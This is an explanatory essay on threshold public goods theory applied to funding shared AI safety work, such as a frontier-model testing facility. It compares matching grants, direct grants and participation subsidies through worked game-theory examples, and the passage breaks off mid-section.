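# Matching grants or direct subsidies for shared AI safety projects that need enough developers to join

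## What is a threshold safety project, and how can an outsider help pay for it?

A threshold safety project is a shared piece of AI safety work that delivers nothing until its funding reaches a set level. For example, a laboratory for testing AI models before their release may never open if it has only half the money it needs for computers and staff. The companies that build the most advanced models (developers, or labs) would all benefit from such a laboratory, as would their customers and the public, but each company would rather its rivals paid. An outside funder, such as a government or a charitable foundation, can give money directly or promise to match what the developers put in, and the two methods can differ widely in cost.

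Economists treat this as a public goods problem. A public good is something that nobody can keep others from enjoying, and that one person can enjoy without leaving less for the next, such as a stable climate or the eradication of a disease. Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues argue in *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* that a company bears the full cost of its own safety measures but captures only part of the benefit, while companies that spent nothing also benefit. Benefiting while leaving the cost to others is called free riding, and if enough companies do it, they collectively do less safety work than would be best for all of them.

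Some developers are now trying to set up a shared body. In *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age* (July 2026), Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, called for an organisation to test the most advanced, or "frontier", models. He based the idea on FINRA, a nonprofit that regulates American brokers and is funded by the firms it regulates (Deutscher, 2026, *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis calls for creation of AI standards body*), and he wanted the leading labs to fund the new body (Fortune, 2026). OpenAI confirmed in September that it was working on a standards body (The Straits Times, 2026, *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body*). Google, OpenAI and Anthropic hoped to launch it, without government oversight, by the end of the year or early in 2027, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes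 Shape*.

### Three developers and one facility

Suppose three developers are each asked for $3 million towards a shared model-testing facility that needs $11 million to open. Each pays the full $3 million or nothing. If the facility opens, every developer gains $0.20 for each dollar in it, whether or not that developer paid, so an $11 million facility is worth $2.2 million to each. The $11 million is the threshold, the $3 million is a developer's contribution and the 0.2 is its stake.

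The numbers come from *Cooperation in Threshold Public Projects with Binary Actions* (Chen, Tao and Yu, 2021), a game theory paper that is not about AI. Its examples are a town that asks residents to donate collectibles for a museum, and countries deciding whether to join a climate agreement. The all-or-nothing choice suits those examples and a developer deciding whether to sign up to a standard. It suits financial contributions less well, since a company could always offer 2 instead of 3.

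Three contributions total 9, which is 2 too little to open the facility without outside money. If a foundation adds the missing 2, the facility can open, but only if all three developers pay. Each developer will still refuse even if the other two pay, because paying means giving up 3 to get 2.2. If it refuses, the total is 8 and the facility does not open, but the developer keeps its 3.

A set of decisions is a Nash equilibrium if no participant could do better by changing only its own decision. With a grant of 2, "all three pay" is not a Nash equilibrium, but "nobody pays" is, because a lone payer would raise the total only to 5 and lose its 3. The funder wants to bring about a cooperative equilibrium, which is one where the project succeeds.

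A bigger grant does not help here. If the foundation gives 6 and the three developers contribute 3 each, the total is 15 and the facility is worth 3 to each developer, which just covers what it paid. But if one developer drops out, the total is 12 and the facility still opens. That developer keeps its 3 and gets a benefit of 2.4, so it ends with 5.4 instead of the 3 it would have had by contributing. The other two have the same incentive to free ride, and if all three do, the foundation's 6 goes unspent and the facility does not open.

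The three stakes add up to only 0.6, so a facility that costs 11 is worth 6.6 to the developers combined. Even as a group, they would be right to refuse to pay the full cost. If the facility is worth building, other people must get the rest of its value, and their benefit is the reason for an outsider to pay.

### What the threshold changes

Without a threshold, every unit of money does some good by itself. A developer with a stake of 0.2 that gives 3 gets back only 0.6, so it loses money whatever the others do. The same is true at any stake below 1.

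With a threshold, the same contribution of 3 can decide whether the facility exists. If the other money totals 8, the last 3 secures the benefit of the whole 11. The developer deciding whether to give it is pivotal, because the project succeeds only if that developer contributes. With a stake of 0.2, it would gain 2.2, still less than the 3 it would pay. With a stake of 0.3, it would gain 3.3, so it would pay. A threshold can therefore raise money from companies that would give nothing to an open-ended appeal. It also makes the project fragile, since a total of 10.9 buys nothing. Too much outside money removes the incentive to contribute by leaving no developer pivotal, as the grant of 6 did.

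A test facility is the best candidate for a real threshold project, because much of its cost comes before the first test. Deutscher notes that testing an advanced model for risks takes a significant amount of hardware, and that Hassabis wants the private sector to supply most of the infrastructure and technical talent. Hassabis also wants the testing body to refresh its tests every quarter, so it would need new funding each year and would have to reach the threshold again each time. A sharp cut-off is still a simplification, because a facility with less money might test fewer models, or test only for help with cyberattacks and not biology. The threshold is then the smallest budget at which the facility is useful at all, which may be well below what its founders ask for.

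For a common standard, the threshold is a number of adopters. If only one developer reports its accidents in a given format, nobody can compare its record with those of other developers. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning a body that would set standards for testing before release and for reporting incidents, and would certify outside auditors, according to Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*. It is unclear whether three adopters are enough. Membership is still unsettled, and the first round of evaluations will probably leave out Meta and many developers of open models, according to 李, in *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, on a Chinese financial news site.

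Plenty of safety work has no threshold. Research into how a model arrives at its answers is useful at any scale, because each additional researcher adds findings and the field's existence doesn't depend on any one company's money. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reported that six companies promised the White House in December 2026 that they would each hire an external auditor by 31 December. These voluntary pledges have no threshold either, because Meta's audit can go ahead whether or not Nvidia's does.

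Blomquist and colleagues sort global goods by how individual efforts combine, which helps distinguish threshold projects from other kinds. They classify shared standards for assessing safety as an aggregate effort, in which contributions add up. A threshold project is an aggregate effort that succeeds only if contributions reach a minimum. A weakest-link problem depends on the least careful developer, so a pool of money does little unless it reaches that developer. A best-shot problem needs only one success, such as a method for proving that a system will behave as specified, so a funder may do better to back the strongest team than to try to get every developer to join.

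### What a facility can withhold from those who do not pay

The three-developer case assumes a pure public good, since everyone benefits once the project opens. Many shared projects are partly club goods. One member's use of a club good leaves no less for the others, but the owners can exclude anyone who has not paid. Blomquist and colleagues give satellite networks and academic journals as examples.

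A test facility would provide several kinds of good. Its published methods are a public good, and so is the lower risk of a serious accident. Access and detailed findings are club goods, because the managers can refuse to run a non-payer's model and can share those findings only with members. When the facility is busy, machine time is a rival good, and so not strictly a club good, because an hour that one developer uses is unavailable to the others. Blomquist and colleagues also class computing power, research funding and specialised staff as rival.

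The Frontier Model Forum, a nonprofit that AI companies support, issues technical reports that anyone can use. In March 2025 it also announced an information-sharing agreement, whose benefits the parties can keep among themselves. To join the Forum, a firm must show, among other things, that it can develop or deploy frontier models at scale and that it has a track record on safety, according to the Forum's *Annual Report FY24 FY25* (2025).

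Whether the facility can exclude non-payers matters a great deal to the funder. The grant of 6 failed because a dropout kept its money and still benefited from the facility. If the facility could withhold the entire benefit from non-payers, the dropout would end with 3, the same as if it had paid, and "all three pay" would become an equilibrium. If the facility could withhold only half, the dropout would end with 4.2, and no grant smaller than the full 11 would change the outcome. The largest benefit of safety testing is probably the one that nobody can withhold, so a funder should not rely on exclusion. Exclusion is also risky, because a developer that the facility turns away may release a model that nobody outside the company has tested.

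### The funder's instruments

A direct grant is a fixed sum that the funder puts into the project whatever the developers do. A matching grant is a promise to add a set amount for every unit that developers contribute. At a rate of two-thirds, for example, the funder adds 2 for every 3 they contribute. A participation subsidy pays a particular developer for joining, and the money goes to the company rather than to the project. An all-or-nothing grant is a fixed sum that the funder gives the project only if a specified number or set of developers joins.

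The table below shows the first three for the three-developer case, in millions of dollars. The last row combines a direct grant with a participation subsidy.

| Funder's offer | Total funding if all three join | A developer that joins ends with | A developer that alone stays out ends with | Funder pays if all three join |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct grant of 2 | 11 | 2.2 | 3 | 2 |
| Direct grant of 6 | 15 | 3 | 5.4 | 6 |
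| Direct grant of 11 | 20 | 4 | 6.4 | 11 |
| Match at two-thirds | 15 | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| Direct grant of 2, plus 0.8 to each developer that joins | 11 | 3 | 3 | 4.4 |

"All three join" is an equilibrium only in the last two rows, where a developer gains nothing by staying out. No direct grant produces that equilibrium. The cheapest direct grant that gets the facility built is 11, which covers its full cost. The match gets it built for 6, and Chen and colleagues use this difference as their example of a match beating a direct grant.

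People often call both the direct grant and the participation subsidy a "direct subsidy", but the table shows why they need separate names. A direct grant makes the facility better for everyone, including a developer that stays out, and a large enough grant makes each developer's money unnecessary. A participation subsidy rewards only the developer that joins. With the 0.8 subsidy, each developer in effect pays 2.2, exactly what the facility is worth to it, and the funder covers the remaining 4.4. A match therefore costs less than a grant to the project alone, but more than a small grant combined with payments to the companies. To use the combined arrangement, however, the funder has to know what each company stands to gain.

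### Three meanings of "cheaper"

In the comparison of 6 with 11, "cheaper" refers to the smallest outlay that makes success possible by allowing a cooperative equilibrium to exist. Chen and colleagues measure cost this way. This is a sensible starting point, but it favors the match. At a match rate of two-thirds, "nobody joins" is also an equilibrium, because a developer that joined alone would bring the total to only 5 and lose its money. Even when the other two join, the third is exactly as well off staying out.

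A funder who needs the facility open by a certain date will care more about how much it must spend to make success the expected outcome. Paying the full 11 does that, whatever the developers expect of one another. A match worth 6 does so only if each developer is fairly confident that the other two will join. The gap of 5 is therefore not a pure saving, because the match gives the funder less assurance that the facility will open.

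The funder and the developers can also lose money if the project fails. Suppose the funder offers the two-thirds match and only two developers join. They put in 6 and the match adds 4, so the project fails with only 10 raised. Without refunds, the funder loses 4 and each developer loses 3. If nobody had joined, the match would have cost nothing, but a direct grant of 6 paid in advance would have been lost. A refund clause would remove these losses. It would also change what the developers do, because they would no longer lose money by joining a project that fails.

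## When will developers fund the project without outside money?

In the three-developer case, the facility needed $11 million and the developers had only $9 million to give, so it could not open without help. Even developers with enough money between them can fail to build a facility that would be worth its cost to them as a group. Chen and colleagues use what they call a pivotal participation game to work out when this happens. Applying the game to AI developers is an interpretation that requires strong assumptions: every developer knows the threshold and everyone's contribution and stake, all decide at the same time, and none can pay another to join.

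### What a developer gains by joining

Write e_i for developer i's contribution, m_i for its stake, τ for the threshold and T for total funding. With no outside money, T is the sum of what the joining developers pay. The payoffs are as follows:

- A developer that stays out keeps e_i. One that joins gives it up.
- If T is at least τ, every developer also receives m_i × T, whether or not it joined.

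A developer stays out unless it is pivotal, meaning that its contribution e_i would raise the total from below τ to at least τ. If the others' contributions already reach τ, the project succeeds anyway. Joining would then cost the developer e_i and raise its benefit by only m_i × e_i, which is less than e_i because its stake m_i is below 1. If the total would fall short of τ even with e_i, the developer would lose its whole contribution and get nothing in return.

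Even a pivotal developer joins only if the project's size, T, is at least e_i/m_i, because it receives m_i × T if it joins and keeps e_i if it doesn't. (Chen and colleagues assume that a developer that would break even joins.) For a contribution of 3 and a stake of 0.2, T must be at least 15.

### The equilibrium band

In a cooperative equilibrium, every member of the coalition must be pivotal and must find the project large enough. A member is pivotal if the total without it, T − e_i, is below τ. Putting the requirements together gives a band for each member:

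max(τ, e_i/m_i) ≤ T < τ + e_i

If a coalition's total is below a developer's band, the project either fails or is worth less to the developer than the developer's contribution. If the total is above the band, the developer can leave and the project will still succeed. A coalition is stable only if its total lies inside every member's band. We don't need to check developers outside the coalition separately, because the project succeeds without them and they have no reason to pay.

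The band is empty for some developers. In the three-developer case, it would have to start at 15 and end below 14. Recruiting more developers of the same kind would not help. Four would raise 12, enough to open the facility, but it would be worth only 2.4 to each, less than the 3 each contributes. Five would raise 15 and the facility would be worth 3 to each, but any one of them could then leave and the remaining 12 would still be enough to open it.

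The band also implies that a group can do without outside money only if its members' stakes add up to at least 1, because each member pays at most m_i × T and the payments must add up to T. The three developers' stakes add up to 0.6, so they need outside money.

A developer whose own contribution would cover the whole threshold never joins. If it did, no other developer's contribution would be needed, so it would pay alone and get back less than it put in.

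Developers that pay different amounts may also be unable to form a stable coalition together. Chen and colleagues give an example with a threshold of 12 and fifteen participants, each with a stake of 0.35. Ten of them can contribute 2 each and five can contribute 5 each. The band runs from 12 to 14 for those who pay 2, and from about 14.3 to 17 for those who pay 5. Six of the small contributors can form a stable coalition with a total of 12, and three of the large ones can form another with a total of 15, but no total falls in both bands. A test facility that charged big labs more than start-ups could have this problem even if all the developers valued it equally.

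### Four developers with enough money

Suppose that three developers can contribute 2 each and have stakes of 0.2 each, while a fourth can contribute 9 and has a stake of 0.5. The threshold is 10. Together the four could raise 15, but the three small developers can raise only 6 without the large one. The large developer would recover its 9 only if the project raised at least 9/0.5 = 18. Even if everyone contributed, it would receive only 0.5 × 15 = 7.5, so it stays out and the project fails.

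This failure is worse for the developers than the one in the three-developer case. Their stakes add up to 1.1, so each dollar in the project is worth $1.10 to them as a group. If the large developer and one small developer paid, their contributions would total 11. The large developer would lose 3.5, the small one that paid would gain 0.2, and the two that stayed out would gain 2.2 each. Those two could cover the large developer's loss and still come out ahead, but developers cannot pay each other in this game.

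The project also fails in large part because each developer must pay the full fee or nothing. Suppose the large developer could pay 4.6 and each small one 1.8, for a total of exactly 10. The large developer would receive 5 and each small one 2, so all four would gain, and the project would fail if any of them paid less. Real companies can usually pay part of what the founders request. If the largest lab refuses, the founders should try a lower fee before concluding that they need outside money.

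### When a sufficient coalition is stable

Chen and colleagues prove that much of this difficulty disappears if e_i/m_i is at most τ for every developer. A cooperative equilibrium then exists whenever the developers' combined contributions reach the threshold. The condition on e_i/m_i means that each developer's contribution, as a share of the threshold, is no larger than its stake. The small developers in the last example just meet it, since each would contribute 0.2 of the threshold and has a stake of 0.2. The large developer does not, because it would contribute 0.9 of the threshold and has a stake of 0.5.

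The proof uses a minimal coalition, which reaches the threshold but would fall short if any one member left, so every member is pivotal. The project is also large enough for every member, because T ≥ τ ≥ e_i/m_i. The total therefore lies inside every member's band.

Adding contributors from largest to smallest until their total reaches τ produces a minimal coalition. This repairs the published proof, which allows any order and so can include a member the project does not need. For example, with contributions of 1, 5 and 5 and a threshold of 10, starting with the 1 produces a total of 11, even though the two 5s are enough.

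In the three-developer case, raising the stakes to 0.3 and adding a fourth developer would make it possible to fund the project without outside money. Each developer would then need a project of only 10 to recover its contribution of 3, and four contributions would total 12, worth 3.6 to each. With five developers, any four would form a stable coalition. The fifth would keep its 3 and still receive 3.6, so every developer would rather be the one left out. The theorem does not determine which four will pay, and nobody paying is still an equilibrium.

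A project can also succeed when the condition fails. The three contributors of 5 in the earlier example form a stable coalition, even though each needs a project of 14.3, which is more than the threshold of 12. In such cases, somebody has to check the possible coalitions against the band, which can be computationally hard for a large group.

### If success is worth a fixed amount

In the pivotal participation game, a bigger project is worth more to everyone, but older models usually give each participant a fixed benefit if the project succeeds, however much money it raises. *Participation and the provision of discrete public goods* (Palfrey and Rosenthal, 1984) studies this case with all-or-nothing contributions. *Group size and collective action in a binary contribution game* (Nöldeke and Peña, 2020) sets out a version in which the project succeeds if enough players contribute. Success is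 worth 1 to each player, and contributing costs c, which is between 0 and 1. If exactly the required number contribute, each of them is pivotal and gains 1 − c by contributing, so none wants to leave. T no longer has to be at least e_i/m_i; success only has to be worth more to a pivotal developer than its contribution.

Nöldeke and Peña consider players who cannot agree on who will pay, so each contributes with the same probability. In equilibrium, the chance that a player's contribution decides whether the project succeeds must equal its cost, c, or everyone would want to change their behaviour. They prove that even in the best equilibrium of this kind, the chance of success falls as the group grows. This happens because each player leaves more to the others. If a project needs two contributors and c is 0.2, their formulas give a success rate of about 96 percent with three players, 91 percent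 with four and 79 percent with ten.

Talking can solve this problem. *The Minimal Contributing Set as a Solution to Public Goods Problems* (van de Kragt, Orbell and Dawes, 1983) reports experiments in which small groups needed a set number of fixed contributions. Groups that could talk named exactly who would pay and always succeeded, while groups that could not talk failed 35 percent of the time. Slightly over half of the successes without talking had more contributors than necessary. The named payers formed a minimal coalition of the kind in Chen and colleagues' proof. Van de Kragt and colleagues suggest the method works because each payer knows that its own contribution is critical and that the other payers are in the same position. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are few and already negotiating, so they look more like the groups that could talk, although they would have to keep their promises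 for much longer than an experimental session.

*Provision of Public Goods* (Bagnoli and Lipman, 1989) covers the case where people can contribute any amount. Its example is a streetlight that each resident values at a fixed sum, and the collector returns all the money if the total falls short of the cost. Any set of payments that adds up exactly to the cost, with nobody paying more than the light is worth to them, is a Nash equilibrium, because a resident would lose the light by paying less and gain nothing by paying more. The split of 4.6 and three payments of 1.8 worked for the same reason. A developer will pay up to m_i × τ to secure a project of size τ, so developers that can vary their payments, and have the cash, can fund the project if their stakes add up to at least 1.

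### What refunds change

Bagnoli and Lipman's game also has equilibria in which the project fails. Suppose that a facility costs 10 and two developers each value it at 6 (their own two-person example, multiplied by ten). If both offer nothing, neither can do better by changing its offer alone, because it would have to pay the full 10. Bagnoli and Lipman argue that careful players would avoid this outcome. Neither developer has any reason to offer more than 6, so each can work out that an offer below 4 is bound to fail. An offer of 4 might succeed, and if it doesn't, the collector returns the money. Without that refund, the developer would risk losing the 4. Once Bagnoli and Lipman rule out strategies that are never better than some alternative, and require the rest to survive small mistakes by other players, every remaining equilibrium funds the project.

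When contributions are all-or-nothing, Palfrey and Rosenthal found that, leaving aside randomised choices, every equilibrium without a refund remains one with it, and the refund can add others. For example, if a project needs four contributors and only two sign up, those two have no reason to withdraw because they will get their money back, and a third has no reason to join because the project would still fail.

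In the pivotal participation game, a refund leaves the equilibrium band unchanged. A member of a successful coalition compares what it gets from the project with the e_i it would keep by leaving, and a refund affects neither amount. A refund therefore could not get the project with the large developer funded, because that developer would still get at most 7.5 in return for contributing 9. The refund removes only the risk of contributing to a project that fails, so a developer can still regret contributing when the others had already raised enough.

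*Voting on Thresholds for Public Goods* (Rauchdobler, Sausgruber and Tyran, 2009) reports the experiment with the payoff closest to this one. Students in groups of three each received 20 points and could contribute any number of them. If the group's contributions reached the threshold, each member received half of the total. Members could not talk, and they made one decision at each threshold without learning the results. The table shows how often groups succeeded when the researchers set the threshold.

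| Threshold, out of 60 points | No refund | Half refunded | Fully refunded |
|---|---|---|---|
| 21 | 75% | 73% | 82% |
| 39 | 58% | 55% | 82% |
| 57 | 17% | 27% | 55% |

Refunds helped most at the threshold of 57, which took nearly all of a group's points to reach. Without refunds, members ended with an average of 7.9 points, down from the 20 they started with. But each column covers only 11 or 12 groups, so the 17 percent is two groups and the 55 percent is six.

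Cartwright and Stepanova (2015), in *The consequences of a refund in threshold public good games*, similarly found that a refund improved results only when players' endowments, the money they had to give, were small relative to the threshold. Alberti, Cartwright and Cartwright (2021), in *Predicting Efficiency in Threshold Public Good Games*, reanalysed those data and concluded that fear of losing money is usually a smaller obstacle than working out who should pay how much. They put the usual success rate at 30 to 70 percent when players can vary their contributions, whereas Bagnoli and Lipman's theory predicts that groups will always succeed. In *No Refund, No Problem* (2025), Jacobson and Spraggon tested a project that pays something on every contribution and more once it reaches a threshold. Almost all groups reached the threshold, and automatic refunds raised contributions only weakly.

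It is less clear whether refunds persuade anyone to join. List and Lucking-Reiley (2002), in *The Effects of Seed Money and Refunds on Charitable Giving*, wrote to 3,000 Florida households to raise money for computers at a university research centre. Promising a refund raised total donations by about 20 percent, but through larger gifts rather than more donors. A developer that must pay either a fixed fee or nothing cannot respond by giving more. Laboratory results for all-or-nothing contributions conflict. Rondeau, Schulze and Poe (1999), in *Voluntary revelation of the demand for public goods*, cite one experiment in which a refund significantly raised contributions and another in which it made no difference. Founders can still offer refunds at little cost by holding the money until they reach the threshold. The case for refunds is strongest when founders need almost every developer to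 join.

### Does a test facility's value grow with its budget?

Who will pay depends on whether a project's value keeps rising once contributions pass its threshold. The three developers that contribute 5 each, with stakes of 0.35, would get only 4.2 from a project at its threshold of 12. They join because their contributions take the total to 15, which is worth 5.25 to each. If the value stayed at 4.2, they would not join. The two-thirds match in the three-developer case also relies on this increase. If the facility's value to each developer stayed at 2.2, none of them would pay.

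The joint standards body that The Information reported on would probably do some work of each kind. Once its members agree on a format for incident reports, a larger budget adds little to the format's value. A larger testing budget does add value, but probably less than proportionally, because sensible managers would run the most important tests first. The pivotal participation game therefore probably overstates the value of money above the threshold, while assuming a fixed value understates it.

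A facility that could open at several sizes may also be underfunded, because a developer can contribute less and still get a smaller facility. Bagnoli and Lipman consider two residents who each value a first streetlight at 1 and a second at 0.7. One light costs 1 and two cost 2.3. The second light therefore costs 1.3 and is worth 1.4 to the pair, so they should build both. But if they raise 2.3, at least one of them pays more than 1. That resident could pay 1 less and lose only the second light, which is worth 0.7 to them. Bagnoli and Lipman propose collecting for one light at a time and returning the money whenever a round falls short. A test facility could likewise raise money for cyberattack tests first and biology tests later. However, the proof that collecting in rounds works requires stronger assumptions about how the players reason than the proof for a single light does.

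Founders who can set the fees don't need to guess how value grows with funding. If each developer's fee, as a share of the minimum budget, is no larger than its stake, even the smallest facility that can open is worth the fee to that developer. A minimal coalition is then stable whether the value rises with further funding or stays fixed.

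## Which costs the funder less, a match or a direct grant?

Outside money has to make the project large enough to be worth each developer's contribution, but not so large that it would still succeed if one of them left. The funder pays the part of the total that the developers don't, so a match and a direct grant cost the same if they produce the same total from the same developers. They differ in how large the total can grow before a developer can leave without making the project fail.

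### The band under each instrument

Chen and colleagues work out the equilibrium band for both instruments. Let S be the coalition and e(S) the sum of its members' contributions. With a direct grant of δ, total funding is e(S) + δ, and the coalition is stable if every member i satisfies

max(τ, e_i/m_i) ≤ e(S) + δ < τ + e_i

With a match at rate ρ, total funding is (1 + ρ)e(S), and the condition becomes

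max(τ, e_i/m_i) ≤ (1 + ρ)e(S) < τ + (1 + ρ)e_i

The lower limit is the same in both cases, because a developer's benefit depends on the size of the project, not on who paid for it. The upper limit is higher with a match. If a developer leaves a grant-funded project, the project loses only that developer's e_i. With a match, it also loses the ρ × e_i that the funder would have added, so the departure is more likely to make the project fail.

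This difference lets a match replace any grant that brings in at least one developer. Suppose a grant of δ sustains a coalition S, and the funder instead offers a match at rate ρ = δ/e(S). If the same developers join, the match adds ρe(S) = δ, so the funder pays the same amount and the project is the same size. The total is still at or above every member's lower limit, which is unchanged. The total was below τ + e_i under the grant, so it is also below the higher limit of τ + (1 + ρ)e_i under the match, and no member gains by leaving. Developers outside the coalition still have no reason to join, as long as a developer gets back no more than a dollar for each dollar the developer pays.

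The proof applies only if the coalition has at least one member, because a match adds nothing if nobody contributes. Only a direct grant lets a funder pay the whole threshold alone.

To find the cheapest offer for a coalition, the funder takes the highest of the members' lower limits and checks that it falls below every member's upper limit. The cost is that total minus e(S). Ten developers can form 1,023 coalitions, which a computer can check instantly. For large groups, Chen and colleagues prove that it is computationally hard even to find an offer whose cost is within a fixed multiple of the lowest. They also give a fast method for finding a grant offer whose cost never exceeds the lowest possible cost or the largest single contribution, whichever is greater. A similar method works for matches if no stake is above one-half.

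### Why the match costs 6 and the grant 11

In the three-developer case, each developer will join only if the total is at least 15, but with a grant the total has to stay below 14. No developer will join because of a grant, so the funder has to pay the full 11.

With a two-thirds match, the funder adds 2 to each developer's 3. This brings the total to 15 and raises the upper limit to 11 + 5 = 16. If one developer leaves, the total falls by 5 to 10 and the facility does not open. With a grant of 6, the total would fall by only 3, and the facility could still open. The match could also work with two developers paying, but it would then cost the funder 9.

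The match costs the funder 5 less than a direct grant, but it raises total spending from 11 to 15. The extra 4 is spent to make the facility worth joining. This may be worthwhile if a larger facility can test more models, but the funder's saving of 5 is not a saving to society.

The developers would also prefer the grant. Each ends with 3 under the match and 5.2 under the grant, because with the grant it keeps its 3 and receives a benefit of 2.2. A developer that expects the funder to pay the full 11 if the match fails therefore has a reason to let the match fail. To get the facility for 6, the funder has to convince the developers that it will not pay 11 later.

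### How the answer changes with the stake

The gap between 6 and 11 depends heavily on the stake of 0.2. To see how much, we keep the threshold at 11 and the three contributions at 3, and give all three developers the same stake, m.

Each developer needs a total of at least 3/m, and the facility needs at least 11. With a grant, the total must stay below 14 however many developers join. With a match and three payers, one departure removes a third of the total. The remaining two-thirds must be less than 11, so the total must be below 16.5. With two payers, one departure removes half, so the total must be below 22. The table shows the cheapest offer at each stake, in millions of dollars.

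| Stake of each developer | Cheapest grant | Cheapest match | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.273 or more | 2 | 2 | At 0.3, both cost 2 |
| Above 0.214 and below 0.273 | 3/m − 9 | 3/m − 9 | At 0.25, both cost 3 |
| Above 0.182 and up to 0.214 | 11 | 3/m − 9 | At 0.2, the grant costs 11 and the match 6 |
| Above 0.176 and up to 0.182 | 11 | 3/m − 6, with two developers paying | At 0.18, the grant costs 11 and the match 10.7 |
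| Below 0.176 | 11 | More than 11, or no match works | At 0.15, the grant costs 11 and the match 14 |

At high stakes, the developers only need help to reach the threshold, and either a match or a grant can provide it. As the stake falls below 0.273, they need a project somewhat larger than the threshold, and the costs of the match and the grant rise at the same rate. At 0.214, the required total reaches 14, and a grant stops working because the facility would still open if any one developer left. The cost of the grant jumps from just under 5 to 11, while the match still costs 5, which is the most the match saves at any stake.

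The saving shrinks as the stake falls further. Below a stake of 0.182, a match can no longer keep three developers in the project, and a match with two developers costs at least 10.5. Below 0.176, paying the full 11 costs less than any match.

Chen and colleagues conclude that matching funds can promote cooperation at no more cost than an external investment, their term for a direct grant. This is true of every grant that brings in at least one developer, but a match can cost the funder more than paying for the whole facility, as it does at a stake of 0.15. The match at that stake buys a larger facility, since two developers add 6 to the funder's 14 for a total of 20. A funder might still choose it to get a facility of that size, but not just to get the facility open.

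The match is strictly cheaper only for stakes between about 0.176 and 0.214, where the three developers together gain between 53 and 64 cents for each dollar in the facility. It is unclear whether real developers fall in this range. Chen and colleagues suggest that stakes in a public project add up to about 1 in practice, which would give each of three developers a stake of about 0.33. At that stake, both instruments would cost 2. Stakes in safety testing may well be lower, because much of the benefit goes to people outside the companies, but they could as easily be below 0.176 as just above it.

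A match has an advantage for a funder who is unsure of the stake, because it works over a wider range. A match at a rate of seven-ninths brings the total to 16, costs 7 if all three developers join, and works at any stake of 0.1875 or more. The largest grant that can bring in all three developers is just under 5, and it fails at a stake of 0.214 or less. If the stake is actually 0.25, the funder pays 4 more than necessary for the match's wider margin.

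### A lower fee can save more than a match

The match costs the funder less than the grant in this example partly because the fee of 3 is high relative to what each developer gets. Suppose the founders instead charge 2.2, the value of a facility of 11 to each developer at a stake of 0.2. The three developers pay 6.6, and a direct grant of 4.4 brings the total to 11. Each developer recovers its fee, and the facility would not open if any of them left. A match at two-thirds would also cost the funder 4.4.

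Lowering the fee therefore cuts the funder's cost from 11 to 4.4 with a grant, while switching to a match at the old fee cuts it only to 6. Lowering the fee also helps at a stake of 0.15, where neither instrument could bring the cost below the full 11 at the old fee. With a fee of 1.65, the developers pay 4.95 and the funder pays 6.05.

A lower fee works because the total no longer has to exceed the threshold. When every developer pays 3 and has a stake of 0.2, nobody will join unless the total exceeds the threshold by 4. Since 4 is more than one developer's fee, one developer can leave a grant-funded project without closing it. At a fee of 2.2, the total can equal the threshold of 11, in which case any departure closes the facility under either a match or a grant. If all developers have the same fee and stake, a match can bring in developers when a grant can't, but only if the total must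 exceed the threshold by at least one full fee to make joining worthwhile.

Founders may have reasons to keep the fee high, since the lower fee funds a facility of 11 while the match at the old fee funds one of 15. But a funder who wants the facility to open should ask whether the fee can be lowered before choosing between a match and a grant.

### Why the instruments tie when success has a fixed value

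In the calculations so far, each developer's benefit grows with the facility's budget. If opening the facility is instead worth a fixed amount v_i to developer i, regardless of the budget, the match loses its advantage.

When contributions are all-or-nothing, a developer is willing to contribute only if v_i is at least e_i and its contribution decides whether the project succeeds. Let W be the combined contributions of all developers whose v_i is at least e_i, and suppose W is below τ. A grant of τ − W brings the total to exactly τ, so the project needs every one of these developers and none of them leaves. A smaller grant would leave the project short. A match at rate (τ − W)/W adds the same amount, and no smaller match would succeed, so a match and a direct grant both cost the funder τ − W.

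For example, if the facility is worth 3.5 to each of the three developers, all three are willing to pay 3, and a match and a direct grant each cost the funder 2. If it is worth only 2.2 to each, none of them is willing to pay 3 however much the funder adds, so a match achieves nothing and the funder has to pay the full 11.

The tie does not depend on how much the willing developers value success. In *On a Class of Threshold Public Goods Games*, Bolle (2014) studies projects whose supporters can differ in importance, as members of the United Nations Security Council do. When success is worth more to each participant than its contribution, any set of supporters that is just sufficient can form an equilibrium, whatever the exact costs and benefits. A funder would gain nothing by raising the benefit to a developer that was already willing.

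The result is similar when developers can choose how much to pay. Bagnoli and Lipman showed that such developers can fund a project of fixed value as long as nobody has to pay more than success is worth to them. Suppose the developers' values sum to V, which is below τ. A grant of δ leaves them to raise τ − δ, which they can do only if it is no more than V, so the smallest grant that works is τ − V. With a match, the developers contribute C and the funder adds τ − C. Since C cannot exceed V, the match also costs at least τ − V. If three developers each value success at 2.2, V is 6.6 and both instruments cost 4.4.

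The funder should pay slightly more than the minimum of 4.4. If it pays exactly 4.4, the developers must pay all that the facility is worth to them, so they gain nothing. Under Bagnoli and Lipman's stricter equilibrium test, success is guaranteed when the facility is worth more to the developers than they must pay, but at 4.4 the two amounts are equal and the project could fail. If the funder pays 5, the developers gain a combined 0.6, and success is guaranteed with either a match or a direct grant.

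Charities sometimes design a match that is equivalent to a grant. In *Matching and Challenge Gifts to Charity*, Rondeau and List (2008) designed an appeal for the British Columbia chapter of the Sierra Club, which needed $5,000 to expand a school programme. In one version of the letter, a donor had already committed $2,500. In another, a donor promised to match the first $2,500 of gifts dollar for dollar. The club would refund everyone if the total fell short of $5,000. Under both offers, supporters therefore had to give $2,500 to reach the goal, and the donor's full $2,500 then went to the programme. Further gifts were not matched. Rondeau and List point out that the two offers lead to equivalent outcomes whether or not the appeal reaches its goal.

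The two-thirds match for the test facility works differently because the funder keeps adding money after the total passes the threshold. It contributes 6 only when all three developers pay, which brings the total to 15. If a developer leaves a project that would otherwise have been above the threshold, the project also loses some of the funder's money. If the funder capped its match at 2, the total with three developers would be only 11, worth 2.2 to each developer, and none would pay the fee of 3. A funder offering a match should check that a cap would not remove the feature that makes the match cheaper.

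### How quickly the value has to grow

The value of a real test facility probably grows with its budget, but less than proportionally. Suppose a facility with a budget of 11 is still worth 2.2 to each developer, but each dollar above 11 adds less than 20 cents.

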